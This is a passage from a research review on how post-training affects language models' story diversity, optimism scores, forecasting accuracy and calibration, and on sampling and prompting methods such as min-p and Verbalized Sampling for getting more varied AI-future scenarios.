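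These samples are small, so the researchers also used automatic judges. The main one described each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then compared the descriptions. It agreed with the human judgements 82% of the time. For most of the models, it chose a second story by the same model 74% to 90% of the time, but it chose a second human story only 31% of the time.

The low figure for people may seem odd, since we might expect human stories to resemble each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the largest models write something like an average story. Suppose the human stories are points spread evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, and the model's stories sit near the centre. Each human story is then 1 away from the centre, but more than 1 away from two thirds of the other human stories. An average story can therefore resemble each human story fairly well while missing most of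 the differences between them.

In line with this, another automatic judge chose the second human story only 7% of the time against stories from four large models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It chose the human story 50% of the time against stories from small OLMo models, which were less like people's. Similarly, a scenario from a leading chat model might seem sensible to nearly every expert but leave out what each of them would have added.

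The study can't show how much of this similarity comes from post-training, because it left out OLMo's 7-billion-parameter base model, whose stories were incoherent and didn't keep to the length limit. Among the tuned checkpoints, the one after SFT repeated itself less than the later ones, choosing its own second story 63% of the time. This fits other evidence that preference optimization can narrow a model's writing.

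### What chat models put in their plots

Similarity measurements don't show what the repeated story is. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's chat model gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, using a one-line prompt that named the nationality.

Most of the stories followed the same plot. Someone who lives in or returns to a small town learns that it is losing its traditions or that a developer threatens it. The hero brings people together, often with a festival, and the community recovers. Of the 50 American stories, 23 had titles beginning with "The Last Train". Of the 50 Norwegian ones, 20 were called "The Whispering Pines", and many added a forest spirit to the plot.

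The model included some serious conflict. Soldiers appear in several Palestinian stories, and in one they force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, protests spread around the world, and a peace agreement lets the villagers go home. In the Israeli stories, the opponent is often a property developer or an unnamed group. Some of these stories involve real danger, but the characters overcome it through local goodwill.

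In a story about AI with this plot, a town might lose its jobs to automation and recover through a community workshop. The story would mention a serious problem without exploring its consequences. This is a guess about how gpt-4o-mini would write, since Rettberg and Wigers didn't ask it to write about AI.

Rettberg and Wigers think the blandness probably comes from both the model's safety training and the text it learned from. Their study has no base model, so it can't separate the two. Naming a nationality may also encourage stories about heritage. People write this plot too. They cite a count of 424 films from Hallmark, an American channel known for gentle romances, in which 40% of the heroines return to their home town. A base model might well produce the same story after a suitable opening.

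*Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023) is closer to the subject of AI. Beguš asked 250 American crowdworkers in 2019, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, to continue a two-sentence story in which a human creates an artificial human. In one version the creator falls in love with it, and in the other somebody else does. Each GPT model wrote 40 stories.

The stories people wrote were about loneliness, grief, obsession, violence and the disapproval of others, as well as love. In one, a man builds a copy of a woman he lost in a fire, and the copy comes to resent being treated as less real. In another, an android finds her owner dead, erases her memories of their years together and shuts down. His family then gives her a new name and makes her the children's nanny.

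The GPT stories usually had a brilliant scientist in a city of the future, and most presented the love affair as a sign of social progress. Few relationships failed, and the stories tended to end with a moral, such as "love knows no boundaries". Beguš calls them overwhelmingly positive about technology and found the GPT-3.5 stories nearly indistinguishable from one another.

GPT-4's stories were less conventional than the people's in at least one respect. A quarter of them had a same-sex relationship, compared with about 7% of the people's. In Pohl's report on the study for the University of California, Beguš said that developers' choices during training can override the values in the original text. That is a plausible explanation for these relationships, and perhaps for the optimism too, but only a comparison with the base versions could confirm it.

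The comparison is also between 250 authors and only two models. A group of different people would probably produce more varied stories than any one of them writing 40 times. The crowdworkers wrote before ChatGPT existed, and all the stories had to include a love affair, which is not typical of writing about AI.

Beguš's results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose chat model's stories kept plenty of sadness. This may be because Li and colleagues gave their models at least 40% of a human story, which might already contain a death or a divorce. Beguš supplied only two sentences, so any sad events had to come from the models. The same is true when someone asks a chat model for a future of AI in a single line.

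### From fiction to AI futures

The results on similarity probably carry over best to stories about AI futures. Chat models repeated themselves with many kinds of prompt, and the likely causes aren't specific to fiction. Twenty stories about AI in 2035 from one chat model would probably be more alike than twenty by different people. Twenty from the base model would probably vary more than the chat model's, if they were coherent.

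The results on emotion carry over less well because government scenarios and newspaper articles are mostly neutral in tone whatever they describe. A sentence reporting that an AI system disabled a country's power grid for a month might count as neutral, while a character's irritation with a chatbot would count as conflict. A chat model could therefore write calmer sentences than its base model while describing as many catastrophes or more.

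The measure of surprise has the same problem. Li and colleagues counted sentences in which somebody seems surprised, curious or confused, but planners want events that would surprise the reader, and a character's surprise is a poor guide to those.

The effect sizes are even less certain. They varied with the collection, the model family and sometimes the wording of the prompt. Most continuations were also only a few hundred words long, and a scenario of several thousand words has more room to drift from its premise or return to a familiar ending. To find out whether base models write darker AI futures, researchers would have to count events such as deaths, lost freedoms and failed institutions separately from how angry or sad the sentences sound.

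## Whether tuning makes predictions brighter or less accurate

A chat model can write stories with little anger in them and still give most ventures a low chance of success, so the tone of its fiction is a weak guide to its predictions. Researchers tested predictions more directly by asking base and chat versions of the same models for probabilities. Post-training raised the "optimism" score of one model family and lowered that of another, though the score measures something narrower than optimism. Post-training has a more consistent effect on confidence. Chat models usually answer about as many questions correctly as their base versions, or more, but they are often far too sure of their answers.

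### What OptimismBench measures

To test for a bias towards good outcomes, Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about study, business, work projects, everyday life, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, for the probability that the student doesn't. They combined the two percentages into a score called Skew:

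$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{success})-\bigl(100-P(\text{failure})\bigr)$$

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. Consistent answers add up to 100 and give a Skew of zero. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The formula gives $70-(100-15)=-15$, which is pessimistic by the paper's rule, although most readers would call the forecast optimistic. The appendix calculates −8 from a similar pair of answers about the student, 72% and 20%, and labels it pessimistic.

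This happens because the formula simplifies to $P(\text{success})+P(\text{failure})-100$, which measures only how far the two answers add up to more or less than 100. A model that gave every startup a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would score zero, as would one that gave the reverse. A model can score as optimistic just by giving high probabilities to whichever outcome the question names.

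Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, which put both success and failure above 50%. They also give the average answers of five other chat models. The last column of the table is calculated from those answers by averaging each model's direct estimate of the chance of success with the chance implied by its answer about failure.

| Chat model | Success | Failure | Skew | Average chance of success |
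|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

The six models have nearly the same outlook when judged by the last column. Claude Sonnet is the only one labeled pessimistic in the benchmark, but by this measure it is about as hopeful as Claude Haiku and Gemini Pro, which are labeled optimistic.

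Fourteen of the 16 chat models in the main test had a positive Skew, from +4.2 to +16.6. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So most chat models overestimate the probability of the outcome they are asked about, at least when they have to judge it themselves. When a scenario stated the probability, such as a 25% admission rate, every model repeated it correctly.

The wording around a question shifted estimates by more than the typical Skew. One favourable sentence, such as a note that a startup's founder had ten years' experience, raised GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet's estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10.

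Changing the type of question could even switch a model's score from optimistic to cautious. In a small pilot, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how significant the opportunities and the risks in a scenario were, and all seven scored as optimistic. When they asked how strongly the models would recommend acting or not acting, six of the seven scored as cautious. The score for opportunities and risks is especially hard to interpret because the two aren't opposites. A model can sensibly rate both as very significant, and the formula would count that as optimism.

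### Eleven base models and their chat versions

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with their chat versions, using the same 60 scenarios.

| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
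| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training raised the score for all four Llama models and lowered it for all five Qwen models. Models in the same family go through similar post-training, so these results effectively test two post-training methods, which had opposite effects. This refutes the general claim that post-training raises the score, but it doesn't show which effect is more common.

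The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness, which can encourage confident answers, while Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness. The paper says Qwen's post-training reduced the bias in all five pairs, but its table shows a reduction in only three. Qwen3-4B started almost at zero and ended at −15.5, and Qwen3-1.7B moved further below zero.

The base scores are less reliable than the chat scores. The instructions run to about 1,000 tokens and require an answer in a strict computer-readable format, which suits a chat model much better than a base model. Only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were usable, as were 11% of those from the Mistral base model. For the other base models, at least 91% were usable. In eight of the 11 pairs, the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so these pairs provide little evidence about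 the largest models.

These results don't show which version expects better futures. The comparison of pairs gives only the combined score, and a rise of 15 points could come from higher estimates of success, higher estimates of failure or both. The scenarios also concern things like selling a bicycle or keeping up an exercise routine, with reasonable probabilities between 20% and 80%. A model's habits on such questions may not carry over to questions about an AI catastrophe, which many people would consider much less likely.

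### Forecasts in the form of stories

OptimismBench can't measure accuracy because its scenarios never happen. To measure accuracy, researchers need questions about real events that happened after a model's training data ended.

For *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (2024), Pham and Cunningham asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in spring 2023 who would win the main Academy Awards in March 2022. Both chat models' training data stopped in September 2021. One prompt listed the nominees and asked directly who was most likely to win. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times. The table shows how often ChatGPT-4 named the real winner.

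| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

(The paper's introduction gives 100% for Best Actor, but that is the figure for Best Supporting Actor.)

Much of the difference came from refusals. When asked directly about Best Actor, ChatGPT-4 named nobody almost half the time and several people in another 26% of trials. It picked one person in 26 trials and was right in 19 of them (73%). Compared with those single picks, the story still did better, but by 24 points instead of 78. For Best Actress, the direct question produced 59 single picks, of which 22% were right, so the story made the picks more accurate there too.

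The 100 trials show how concentrated the model's answers were on one name, but they test its accuracy on only five awards. A model can repeatedly pick the same name and still be wrong. In ChatGPT-3.5's stories, J. K. Simmons won Best Supporting Actor 83% of the time and Olivia Colman won Best Actress 69% of the time, but neither actually won.

ChatGPT-4's perfect score for Best Supporting Actor might mean that it was exposed to some text from after the ceremony. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking both models for lottery numbers, basketball results and top films from early 2022, and both failed. Their failure makes live internet access unlikely, but a model could have learned a famous Oscar result without learning the lottery numbers.

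Results for the economy were weaker. ChatGPT refused to forecast inflation directly, so the researchers asked it to write a speech listing each month's figures. When the speaker was an unnamed economics professor, the figures were usually wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, who chaired the US central bank, ChatGPT-4's answers varied more and came closer to a survey of what consumers expected than to actual inflation. Telling it that Russia had invaded Ukraine, which was true, made the answers less accurate. Changing the speaker changed the forecast, much as clues about the author change what a base model writes.

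The study compares two ways of prompting chat models and includes no base model, although a later version of the paper has "Base ChatGPT" in its title.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports a much larger test of 12 chat models. The main set had 334 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the models' training data ended. Each model received short summaries of news from before the outcome was known. Lu either asked the models directly for a probability or had them write a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened.

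Lu scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows six of the 12 models.

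| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the story, and DeepSeek v3 did worse than if it had answered 50% every time. The other model, Qwen3-235B, improved slightly. Ten of the 12 also did worse on another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each question opened.

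Lu's models would answer when asked directly, so the story format wasn't needed to get around refusals, and it caused problems. Lu had to insist that the two experts were never wrong, because otherwise some scripts had them sighing over a failed prediction. The Claude models also became far too cautious in the story format, giving probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

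This evidence covers many more events than the Oscars study, so it better shows whether stories help chat models forecast, and it suggests that they usually don't. It doesn't cover base models, which normally answer in the form of a story or an article. Someone who uses a chat model to write a vivid account of AI in 2035 should still ask separately, in plain words, how likely its main events are.

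### Confidence before and after post-training

Forecasters also need to know how far to trust a probability. A model is well calibrated if claims it gives a 70% chance of being true turn out to be true about 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated without being informative. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

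Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that was right:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_m-\text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 50% of them right. The error is $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0=0.12$.

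*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes evidence that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training damages this calibration even when accuracy rises. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 made the problem widely known.

A newer experiment separates the effect of training from that of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They gave the chat models the questions twice, once in the same plain format as the base models and once in the usual chat template. These are the averages over the six pairs:

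| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Chat, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Chat, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The chat models chose the right answer more often, but their probabilities were worse by both measures. Most of the decline appeared even with the plain prompt, so it came from the training. The size of the effect varied widely. In the chat template, calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model.

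Accuracy doesn't always improve either. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that, on a harder test, tuning raised accuracy in three Gemma and Qwen models and lowered it in four. Calibration error rose sharply in all seven. In the largest, Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.04 to 0.48. The chat version of that model was right 48% of the time, so its error would have been only slightly higher, at 0.52, if it had been completely certain of every answer.

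These calibration errors come from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters A to D. Both base and chat models did much worse when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to write, as a percentage, how confident they were that each possible answer was correct. The average calibration error was then 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for chat models in the chat template. So if an invented economist in a base model's continuation gives a 30% chance of an AI disaster, there is little reason to trust the number, even though the model's underlying probabilities may be well calibrated.

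Chat models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed them identical answers, either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply, depending on how the researchers asked. A planner who wants a chat model to judge its own scenario could therefore try pasting the scenario into a new conversation as if someone else had written it.

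### Counting sampled answers

Another way to get a probability from a model is to sample many answers and count them, which is similar to sampling many futures. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers to a question about the capital of France were Paris, however worded, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They tested many base and chat models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and mathematics questions.

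Base models were well calibrated on nearly all of these tests when they answered briefly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the penalty used in pretraining. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could lower its penalty by making its most likely answer slightly less likely in those cases. Pretraining should produce such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

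Preference optimization and reinforcement learning don't use this penalty, so nothing pushes the model back towards calibration. One family of models based on Mistral 7B stayed fairly well calibrated after SFT but became much too confident after DPO.

SFT isn't always so harmless. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that models were overconfident on multiple-choice questions after instruction tuning, whichever dataset the developers had used. The two results are compatible because SFT lowers the penalty on its own example answers, and a model can fit those well and still be overconfident about exam questions that look nothing like them. In the same paper, label smoothing reduced the overconfidence with almost no effect on accuracy. This method trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example.

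Even if a base model is well calibrated on trivia, the share of catastrophes among its continuations may not be a good estimate of risk. A short trivia question has one correct answer, and the training text contains many similar questions with their answers. For AI in 2035, there are no answers to learn from, and that share depends heavily on the genre of the opening text.

Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, because they couldn't predict which answer their reasoning would reach. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. A scenario of several pages reaches its outcome through many steps too, so the share of samples with a given ending could be a similarly poor estimate of its probability.

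### Training for good forecasts

Post-training can also improve probabilities if developers reward it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that forecasts real events and receives the negative of its Brier score as a reward. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the model answers $p$, the expected penalty is:

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the answer, so the model does best by answering $p=q$. Exaggerating in either direction lowers its reward. Most benchmarks, by contrast, give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by always guessing confidently.

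*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports that further training made two 14-billion-parameter models significantly more accurate on 2,300 forecasting questions. For one of them, the share of very good forecasts (a Brier score below 0.05) rose from 23% to 33%, and the share of very bad ones (above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Both papers call their starting models "base", but neither started from a raw base model. The first used an instruction-tuned model, and the second used models such as DeepSeek-R1 14B.

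Systems built on tuned models now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from this group. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since, so the comparison is less certain than a direct contest.

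Metaculus runs a forecasting contest between professionals and bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. In the summer contest, professionals still took the top four individual places.

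Developers have evidently built good forecasters out of ordinary chat models despite those models' overconfidence. But the results don't show that post-training itself improves forecasts, because these systems add much else. The leading ForecastBench entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A base model with the same help might do better or worse. The contests also use questions that resolve soon enough to score, so a bot's record in them is only indirect evidence about its forecasts for AI in 2035.

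## Loosening a chat model by sampling and prompting

Most people can only use a chat model, so to get more varied futures from it they must change either the sampling settings or the prompt. Asking for several futures at once works better than raising the temperature, which mostly adds errors.

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests from the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B. On average, the base model gave about eight distinct answers per request, and the chat model gave fewer than three. But a reward model scored the chat model's answers far higher for quality (7.62 against 1.28), so a good way of loosening a chat model has to recover the lost variety without losing much of that quality.

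### Why a higher temperature mostly adds errors

In the earlier four-futures example, raters' taste for familiar text turned shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% into 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. A temperature of 3, applied to whole futures, would exactly restore the original shares. But a program can't do that, because it would need the probability of every text the model could write. It applies the temperature to one token at a time instead, and at most points in a text nearly every token in the vocabulary would be wrong.

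Suppose one token has a probability of 95% and 1,000 poor ones share the other 5%, which gives each of them 0.005%. At $T=2$ the program takes square roots, and the poor tokens' share becomes:

$$\frac{1000\sqrt{0.00005}}{1000\sqrt{0.00005}+\sqrt{0.95}}\approx\frac{7.07}{7.07+0.97}\approx0.88$$

The next token is now nonsense 88% of the time.

To see what happens to the plot, suppose instead that after the words "By 2035, the AI industry had", "grown" has a probability of 94%, "collapsed" has 1%, and 1,000 words that make no sense there share the remaining 5%.

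| Temperature | "grown" | "collapsed" | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 77% | 1.7% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 2.0% | 57% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.2% | 87% |

The probability of "collapsed" never rises much above 2% at any temperature. Raising the temperature lowers the probability of "grown", but nearly all of the difference goes to the nonsense words because there are so many of them.

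The chance of sampling a nonsense token is usually smaller than this in real text, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists temperatures of 1.0 to 1.2 as common for creative writing. But small risks add up over a page. If each token has a 1% chance of being poor, a 300-token page has about a 5% chance of containing no poor tokens ($0.99^{300}$).

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a study of 14 real models. It describes next-token probabilities that fall steeply over the first few tokens, then trail off into a long tail of sensible and senseless tokens. When asked for a random city anywhere in the world, GPT-5.5 kept answering Valparaíso, Chile.

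To measure the effect of temperature exactly, researchers asked a small OLMo chat model for strings of random digits, because they could calculate the probability of every valid string. Raising the temperature made rare strings more likely, but the total probability of invalid outputs grew even faster. The trade-off was worse for four-digit strings than for two-digit ones, and it may be worse still for scenarios, which have far more points at which they could branch.

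### Cutting off the tail

Programs can remove unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p sampling compares each token with the most probable one and keeps token $i$ only if:

$$p_i\ge p_{\min}\times\max_j p_j$$

Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With $p_{\min}=0.1$, a token needs a probability of at least 8% to be kept if the top token has 80%, but only 0.5% if the top token has 5%. Min-p therefore keeps more options when the top token's probability is low.

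The result can depend on whether the program makes the cut before or after it applies the temperature. These are the results for the same sentence at $T=2$:

| Order of steps | "grown" | "collapsed" | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p of 0.95, then temperature | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Temperature, then top-p of 0.95 | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Min-p of 0.1, then temperature | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature, then min-p of 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0% |

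A well-placed cut raises the unusual future from 1% to 9%, and a badly placed one either removes it or lets the nonsense through.

The example favors both methods because "collapsed" is more probable than any single nonsense word. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether real models consistently rank sensible tokens above senseless ones. They had a model complete a text from each of many possible next tokens, then had a judge model decide whether each result made sense. Sensible tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed in with senseless ones, so no cut-off could keep all the sensible tokens and drop all the senseless ones. Larger models ranked them only slightly better.

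These losses multiply. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the sensible continuations at each of 20 branching points, it keeps only about 1% of the sensible texts ($0.8^{20}$).

The researchers also tried an ideal filter that kept only tokens the judge had approved, using it for just the first two tokens and then sampling normally. The texts scored 0.40 for variety of meaning, against 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p at their best settings. Top-p did no better than no cut-off. The scores varied a lot between prompts, so the gaps are uncertain, but the result suggests that chat models can still write unusual texts that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

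The evidence behind min-p's strong reputation is weak. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported a better balance of creativity and coherence, especially at high temperatures. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reexamined the human ratings behind that claim and found that the original analysis had left out a third of them. They compared min-p with both top-p and plain temperature sampling on quality and diversity at three temperatures. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant advantage for min-p in one of the 12 comparisons, for quality at a temperature of 3.

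A second round of human ratings gave a similar result. Min-p came out ahead only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other settings. Lowering the temperature is a better way to get good, varied text than keeping it very high and using min-p to compensate.

Newer sampling methods can keep text readable at extremely high temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) used a judge model to compare text sampled with its method at a temperature of 10 with text made by always taking the most probable token. The judge model preferred the sampled text 53% of the time, but the comparison doesn't show whether the plots varied.

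### Remedies tested on stories

In their June 2026 study, Thennal D K and Hatzel tested the usual remedies on whole stories. They sampled from three tuned checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and several top-p settings. An automatic judge decided which of two stories was closer to a third.

Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature mattered only for the checkpoint after SFT, which the paper counts as not yet aligned. The judge chose that model's own second story as the closer match 99% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 77% of the time at 1.0. Results for the checkpoints after preference optimization and reinforcement learning barely changed.

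The highest temperature in this test was 1, the normal setting, so the SFT model's improvement mainly shows that a low temperature does harm. The lack of change in the later checkpoints is more informative. If a model has settled on a plot, sampling again may only change the wording. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* similarly argues that collapse isn't purely a matter of individual tokens, so rules based only on token probabilities can't reliably fix it.

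Thennal D K and Hatzel also had models, this time including the large commercial ones, take turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each model saw all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and had to write one as different from them as possible. This made each model's stories less like its own earlier ones, but they remained much more like other models' stories than like human ones. The researchers concluded that none of the remedies they tried helped meaningfully.

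Comparing one model with many human authors sets a strict standard. A planner may be satisfied with five futures that differ from one another, even if five people would have written more varied ones. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also found, in tests on book reviews and computer code, that simple changes to sampling and prompting were not enough.

### One request, written five ways

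Changing the prompt can still greatly affect how much a chat model's answers vary. The table shows the main approaches applied to one request.

| Approach | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Write a scenario for AI in 2035. |
| Plain list | Write five scenarios for AI in 2035 in which different things happen. |
| List with probabilities | Write five scenarios for AI in 2035 and give the probability of each. |
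| Assigned drivers | Write a scenario for AI in 2035 in which the licensing law failed and AI progress stalled in 2029. |
| Document type | Write a chronicle of AI from 2027 to 2035, with a dated entry for every six months. |

Asking for a plain list of scenarios in one request increases variety because the first scenario is in the model's context when it writes the second. With five separate requests, the context doesn't include the other answers, so the model can give the most typical one every time.

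The gain is largest for short answers. Zhang and colleagues asked several chat models 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 answers per question. On average, the models gave 10% of the correct answers when asked for one at a time, 64% when asked for lists of 20, and 51% when asked for another answer in each new message of one conversation. Some models did poorly with that last approach, including Claude 4 Sonnet, which gave only 20% that way, compared with 60% with lists.

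Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods designed to vary a small set of answers soon produce repeats. A person who asks for five scenarios in each of ten conversations may get much the same five each time.

### Verbalized Sampling

The third prompt in the table is a simple form of Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy for mode collapse. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any prompt. A request for one scenario therefore produces a stock scenario, while a request for a range of scenarios with their probabilities should produce a varied list, perhaps similar to the range the model learned in pretraining.

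The method starts with a request for several answers, usually five, each with a numerical probability. The model writes all five texts and their numbers in a single reply. For the 2035 request, it might produce:

| Scenario | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly through offices | 0.35 |
| Strict licensing holds AI back | 0.25 |
| Investment in AI collapses | 0.20 |
| Two companies control most AI | 0.12 |
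| People lose control of an AI system | 0.08 |

The user can then keep the whole list or draw one scenario from it, with equal chances or according to the stated probabilities. Loss of control comes up in 8% of weighted draws and 20% of equal ones, and it is always present if the user keeps the whole list. The user can repeat the request to collect more answers. Zhang and colleagues made six requests for five texts each in their creative-writing tests and counted all 30.

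Verbalized Sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as separate requests did, measured by the average difference in meaning between texts. The table shows story scores for six of the nine models.

| Model | Separate requests | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 29.6 | 34.6 |
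| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| o3 | 25.6 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8 | 28.6 | 34.8 |

The plain list accounts for about three fifths of the gain, averaged over the nine models. The probabilities added almost nothing for GPT-4.1. Verbalized Sampling also lowered a judge model's quality score by five or six points out of 100 for GPT-4.1 and Llama, but not for o3 or Gemini.

Human raters saw a larger benefit from asking for probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories at 2.74 for separate requests, 2.76 for a plain list and 3.06 for Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, most of the improvement came from the plain list. These ratings cover only ten topics and one model for each kind of writing.

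Zhang and colleagues compared Verbalized Sampling with a base model only for poems, using the 70-billion-parameter Tulu models. The Llama base model scored 45.4 for diversity. After preference optimization, the chat model scored 10.8 with separate requests (24% of the base model's score) and about 30 with Verbalized Sampling (67%). The 67% is a ratio of diversity scores, so it doesn't mean the chat model recovered two thirds of the poems or ideas the base model could produce.

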